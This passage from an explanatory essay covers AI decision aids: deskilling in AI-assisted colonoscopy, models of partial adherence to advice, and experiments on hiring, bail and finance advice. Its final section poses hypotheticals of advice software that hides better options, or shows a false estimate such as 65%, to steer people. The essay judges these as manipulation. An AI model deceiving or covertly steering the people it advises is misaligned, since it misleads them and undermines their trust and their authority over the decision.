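A large American study mostly avoids this problem because it compared different hospitals. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 veterans' facilities that had received AI devices and 97 control facilities. Using the devices raised adenoma detection among doctors at every skill level. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI's help are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that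 AI prevents cancers or deaths.

Most of the evidence on lost skill covers short periods. The Polish study compared two periods of about three months, and the programmers took their quiz minutes after the task. Those who used the assistant might have caught up with the other group after a few weeks of using Trio at work, or they might have kept asking the assistant and fallen further behind.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals regularly have doctors work or train with the AI off, and record their performance with and without it separately. This would give doctors the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed and show whether their unaided skill was falling. But if the AI does help doctors find adenomas, they will miss some that they would otherwise have found if it is switched off during real examinations. Practising on recorded or simulated examinations would avoid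 that harm, though doctors may search more carefully when they know someone is testing them.

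## Choosing advice when only some people will follow it

An organisation that knows how often its staff follow advice can both forecast the results and change the advice. If a plan works only when people carry out all of it, and staff usually carry out half, a less ambitious plan may do more good.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out when the best action is not the best one to recommend. Most recommendation software calculates the best action and advises it as if people always complied, but they often don't. In a field experiment the paper cites, merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%.

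### A model of partial adherence

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. The model starts with two of them: the *baseline policy*, which is what the person would do without advice, and the policy that the algorithm recommends. The person follows each recommendation with probability *t* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her actual behaviour is a mixture of the two, called the *effective policy*:

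effective policy = *t* × recommended policy + (1 − *t*) × baseline policy

When one decision affects the next, following advice only some of the time can be worse than ignoring it. Following a recommendation can put a person in an unfamiliar situation, where her usual habits do harm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. In one version of their calculation, someone who always follows the advice raises her total payoff from 0.50 to 0.55. Someone who follows it sometimes, but less than 95% of the time, ends up below 0.50. If she follows it half the time, she gets less than 0.28.

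They also prove that this loss has no upper limit. For any follow probability between 0 and 1, advice designed for people who always follow it can leave a person worse off than no advice by any amount, depending on the problem.

### Ambitious and modest advice

Suppose software advises doctors about patients whose current drug works poorly. The ambitious advice is to stop the current drug and start a stronger one. If the doctor does both, the outcome is worth 10. If she does only one, the patient gets either no drug or a dangerous combination, and the outcome is worth 0. If she does neither, it is worth 4. The modest advice is to raise the dose of the current drug, and the outcome is worth 6 if she does and 4 if she doesn't.

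If she follows each step with probability *t*, independently of the other, she takes both with probability *t*² and neither with probability (1 − *t*)². The average payoffs are:

ambitious advice = 10*t*² + 4(1 − *t*)² = 14*t*² − 8*t* + 4

modest advice = 6*t* + 4(1 − *t*) = 4 + 2*t*

The ambitious advice is better when 14*t*² is greater than 10*t*, which means when *t* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

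| Follow probability *t* | Ambitious advice | Modest advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.7 | 5.26 | 5.40 |
| 0.9 | 8.14 | 5.80 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 6.00 |

If a doctor follows 70% of recommendations, recommending the better, more ambitious treatment is worse than recommending the less ambitious one. If the doctor follows only half, it is even worse than giving no advice, which has a value of 4.

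### Two hospitals with the same average

If a hospital knows only that its doctors follow 70% of recommendations on average, it doesn't know enough to choose between the two kinds of advice.

| How the average of 0.7 arises | Ambitious advice | Modest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Every doctor has *t* = 0.7 | 5.26 | 5.40 |
| Half have 0.9 and half have 0.5 | 5.82 | 5.40 |
| 70% always follow and 30% never do | 8.20 | 5.40 |

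The value of the modest advice rises in a straight line with *t*, so only the average matters. The value of the ambitious advice contains *t*², so the gains from doctors with a high *t* outweigh the losses from doctors with a low one. With an average of 0.7,

value of ambitious advice = 5.26 + 14 × variance of *t* between doctors

The ambitious advice is better when the variance of *t* is above 0.01. A hospital where half the doctors have a *t* of 0.8 and half have 0.6 has a variance of exactly 0.01, which puts it right at the threshold.

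If the hospital knew each doctor's *t*, it could give the ambitious advice to those with 0.9 and the modest advice to those with 0.5. The average payoff would be 6.57, compared with 5.82 for the best single recommendation. So the spread of the doctors' responses matters as well as their average, and the hospital would gain from knowing how each doctor responds.

In the last row of the table, nobody takes just one step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that in any case like this, where each person follows either all of the advice or none of it, the best decision is also the best advice, whatever share of people follow it.

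The example assumes that the software recommends both steps at once. If it could check whether the doctor had stopped the old drug, it would recommend the new one only to doctors who had. The others would get 4 instead of risking 0. The ambitious advice would then be worth 10*t*² + 4(1 − *t*), which beats the modest advice whenever *t* is above 0.6. At 0.7 it would be worth 6.10. Checking what people have done can therefore make ambitious advice the better choice for people who would otherwise need something simpler.

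### When the follow rate makes no difference to the advice

An adviser doesn't need to make these adjustments if *t* is close enough to 1, because the standard advice, designed for perfect followers, is then still the best. How close it has to be depends on what people do when they don't follow the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a patient for whom a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose in each period. If the doctor's habit was to give the low dose, the standard advice remained best only for a *t* of at least 0.82, and ignoring adherence could lose up to 6.5% of the achievable result. If her habit was to give the high dose, the standard advice remained best down to a *t* of 0.20, and the loss was close to zero.

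The follow rate also doesn't change which advice is best when each decision is independent of the others, as when unrelated patients arrive one after another. Bail decisions are roughly independent too. In these cases, a low *t* only reduces the benefit of the advice.

When only the range of *t* is known, planning for its lowest value gives the best guaranteed result. For doctors between 0.5 and 0.9, this means giving the modest advice, which guarantees 5.00, compared with 3.50 for the ambitious advice. But the ambitious advice does better on average for an even mix of the two types, so planning for the lowest value suits a hospital that cares more about the worst case than the average.

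The model's main weakness is that it treats overruling as random. It uses a single probability that advice is followed, while the formula for final accuracy has separate probabilities for right and wrong advice. A doctor who overrules a recommendation because she has noticed an allergy is improving the decision, but an adviser using this model would count that as low adherence and plan around it.

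### Four ways to respond to a recommendation

When people overrule advice for good reasons, the best advice can change even for decisions that stand alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) studies a manager who decides whether to hire an applicant. The software can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or make no recommendation. For any one applicant, the manager's response is one of four types.

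| Type | If the software recommends rejection | If it makes no recommendation | If it recommends hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Own decision | Own decision | Own decision |
| Comply | Rejects | Own decision | Hires |
| Defy | Hires | Own decision | Rejects |
| Change | Opposite of own decision | Own decision | Opposite of own decision |

The same manager can comply for one applicant and ignore the recommendation for the next. McLaughlin and Spiess set aside the last two types, which make sense mainly when the software is bad or the manager has perverse incentives.

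With only the first two types left, a recommendation to hire changes the outcome only when the manager would otherwise have rejected the applicant and is willing to comply. So the software should recommend hiring if hiring is the better choice for those applicants. Standard software instead recommends hiring if it is better on average for all applicants with the same data, including those the manager would have hired anyway.

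McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people recruited online. Each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants and could win a bonus for being right. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of those in communications. The software had only each applicant's personality type, from A to E. Someone who used either piece of information perfectly would get 76% of decisions right.

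One version of the software, called Predictive, recommended whatever was right for most applicants of a given type. Another, called Complementary, left the engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them regardless of the advice. The two differed only for type E. At least half of all type-E applicants were good, so Predictive recommended hiring them. But most of the type-E applicants in sales and communications were bad, so Complementary recommended rejecting them. Two other versions made no recommendation for some types.

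| Software | Correct decisions | Recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Predictive, sometimes silent | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, sometimes silent | 80.1% | 28.2% |

People overruled Complementary more often than Predictive but made better decisions with it. An employer who chose the software that managers followed most often would have picked the worst of the four. People using Complementary also made better decisions than any software could have made alone, which is rare in studies of AI advice.

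A perfectly rational person would have made only one mistake in 25 with the last version in the table, but real participants did no better with it than with the simpler Complementary version, perhaps because its rule was harder to understand.

The experiment suited this approach unusually well because its designers knew exactly what participants could see and could safely assume that nobody would reject an engineer. An employer seldom knows what its managers have noticed in an interview. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest looking at where managers make mistakes without help and concentrating the recommendations there. But managers may respond differently once the software changes. If it starts recommending almost everyone, for example, they may stop taking a recommendation as a sign of quality.

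### Advising only when it is likely to help

Software can also decide case by case whether to give advice, if it first asks for the person's own answer. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online participants each estimated how likely 50 real defendants had been to violate the terms of their release. After each estimate, a program decided whether to show the participant an algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained this program on 6,250 earlier human predictions to identify when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's.

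| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average error | Adopted it exactly when it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.0 points | |
| Always | 42.2 points | 31% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 42.2 points | 68% |
| When the program expected it to help | 37.8 points | 74% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 34.7 points | 72% |

(The errors are large because each defendant either did or didn't violate the terms, so an estimate of 30% is always wrong by 30 or 70 points.)

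The program showed the estimate in 37% of cases, and people did better with this selective advice than with constant advice. They roughly matched the algorithm's average error of about 40 points, but the algorithm did slightly better on a measure that gives large errors more weight. The last row is an upper limit on performance, since no real program can check the outcome in advance.

Selective advice also helped people keep doing something they did well. Without advice, people gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People who got selective advice still predicted zero 11.0% of the time.

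Selective advice led to a smaller average error than constant advice, and to a different mix of mistakes. If a court counts anyone rated above 30% as high-risk, people with selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who went on to violate their terms, compared with 42% for people with constant advice. But they wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who did not violate their terms, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. A court that worries most about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

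In the group that saw the algorithm's estimate at random, people who happened to receive it less often were more likely to adopt it. Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect* and suspect that people get used to constant advice and stop noticing it. The correlation was modest (−0.23), and the experiment can't show how much the effect contributes to the much larger gap between 31% and 68%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, extend Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model by letting the software give no advice. Each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty for the interruption, and the software gives advice only when the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. Suppose the penalty in the drug example is 1.5. Giving no advice yields 4, so a doctor with a *t* of 0.9 should get the ambitious advice, which gains 4.14. A doctor with a *t* of 0.5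 should get none, because even the modest advice gains only 1. The people least likely to follow advice therefore get the least of it, including those who need it most.

### Who accepts more advice from an adviser that is sometimes silent

Giving advice less often can spare people bad suggestions, and it may also make them more receptive to the advice they do get. A later experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this second benefit depends on the person. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Every decision had two equally good options and two or three bad ones, and the AI recommended only good ones.

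One group got advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and the AI then withheld advice on two of the middle decisions. On each of the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the person hadn't chosen, in both groups, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

| Participants | Switched after constant advice | Switched after selective advice |
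|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall among the less confident group could be. Given the mix of people in this experiment, the overall acceptance rate was between 64% and 65% with either kind of adviser. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that abstention made no difference.

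Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who see themselves as experts get tired of comparing advice with their own judgment, and that occasional silence gives them a rest. The study's design allows another explanation. When one group got no advice, the other was advised to take a good option, even though following that advice could mean giving up an equally good one. Confident people in that group may have found this annoying and accepted less advice later. If so, the rise to 53.3% shows the harm of pointless advice more than the benefit of silence.

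People can also accept more advice without making better decisions. Participants who had already picked a good option gained nothing by switching to the other one. Wolczynski and colleagues report exploratory evidence that abstention made self-perceived experts more accurate, but the AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment didn't test whether abstention would also have led them to accept more bad advice.

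The researchers withheld advice at random so that people's reactions wouldn't depend on a particular rule for when to abstain. A real system would withhold advice mostly on hard cases. Less confident users would lose its help where they felt they needed it, and their acceptance of its advice might fall further than it did in the study.

### Whether tailored advice is manipulation

Someone who asks for advice usually expects the adviser's honest opinion of what is best. The doctor with a *t* of 0.5 gets a recommendation to raise the dose, although the software calculated that a different treatment would be better. She hasn't been told this, and will probably believe that the higher dose is best.

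Tailoring advice can even involve false statements. The pathologists in an earlier experiment moved about 44% of the way from their own estimate towards the AI's. Suppose one of them thinks that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI's estimate is 40%. To bring her final answer to 40%, the software would have to display 65%. A colleague who copies the AI would record 65%, and anyone who discovered the trick would have good reason to distrust every later estimate.

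Noti and Chen avoid this by separating their system into two parts. One part estimates the risk and is designed only for accuracy. The other decides whether to show that estimate but can't change it. Noti and Chen acknowledge that someone could misuse such technology to steer people towards decisions that are bad for them.

Developers' rules for general-purpose assistants are also relevant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists the headings of an earlier version, including "Do not lie", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't be sycophantic", which means not telling people what they want to hear. A ban on lying plainly rules out the false 65%, but it is less clear whether it rules out recommending the higher dose without mentioning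 the stronger drug. Expressing uncertainty doesn't settle the matter either, because the software's estimates may leave little uncertainty about which treatment is better, and only about how the doctor will respond.

One argument for tailoring advice is that good human advisers do it too. A doctor may prescribe a once-a-day pill because she knows the patient would forget to take a more effective one four times a day. Few people would call this manipulation, especially if she tells him why. A reasonable test is whether the advice would still work if the person knew how the adviser had chosen it. The doctor's prescription passes this test, but the false 65% doesn't, because it works only if the person doesn't know how it was chosen.

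The hiring experiment passes as well. Participants could see which recommendation the software gave for each personality type and knew that it had no information about the role, and Complementary still produced the best results. The finance experiment fails, because participants read that the AI would give input when it was useful, but the AI withheld input at random. This was a legitimate way to study their reactions, but a company that wanted the same rise in acceptance would have to use a rule that matched its description.

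In the drug example, openness might make tailoring unnecessary. The ambitious advice fails because some doctors take only one of the two steps. If the software explained that taking one step is worse than taking neither, more of them might do both or neither. If 70% did both and 30% did neither, the ambitious advice would be worth 8.20, far more than the modest advice. The explanation should help doctors who thought half the plan was a sensible compromise, though not those who forget the second step.

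Withholding advice is harder to defend on these grounds, because people can't question an estimate they never see. Noti and Chen's program was right about whether to show the estimate 74% of the time, so in about a quarter of cases it either showed one that didn't help or hid one that would have. A button that reveals the hidden estimate would let people decide for themselves, but it might also bring back some of the harm that hiding the estimate prevents. Their experiment didn't include such a button.

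The objection is strongest when the adviser and the person want different things. McLaughlin and Spiess's method improves whatever outcome the designer has chosen, and it allows for managers with other preferences. If a manager prefers to hire his friends, an employer may fairly design advice to work around that preference. But when a judge overrules a risk score, she is making a decision the law gives to her. Advice designed to get past her objections would move part of that decision to whoever designed the software, without anyone having to say so.

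Tailoring advice to each person also requires a record of how that person responds to advice, and using the record can prevent a wrong classification from being corrected. A doctor classed as a poor follower gets only modest recommendations, so she never has the chance to show that she would carry out an ambitious one, and her patients keep getting the second-best treatment. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note, nobody can tell whether a person is following advice when it matches what she would have done anyway, and such matches become more common as the software fits its advice more closely to her habits. The hospital could check whether her classification was still right by occasionally giving her the ambitious advice, with an explanation of why both steps matter.
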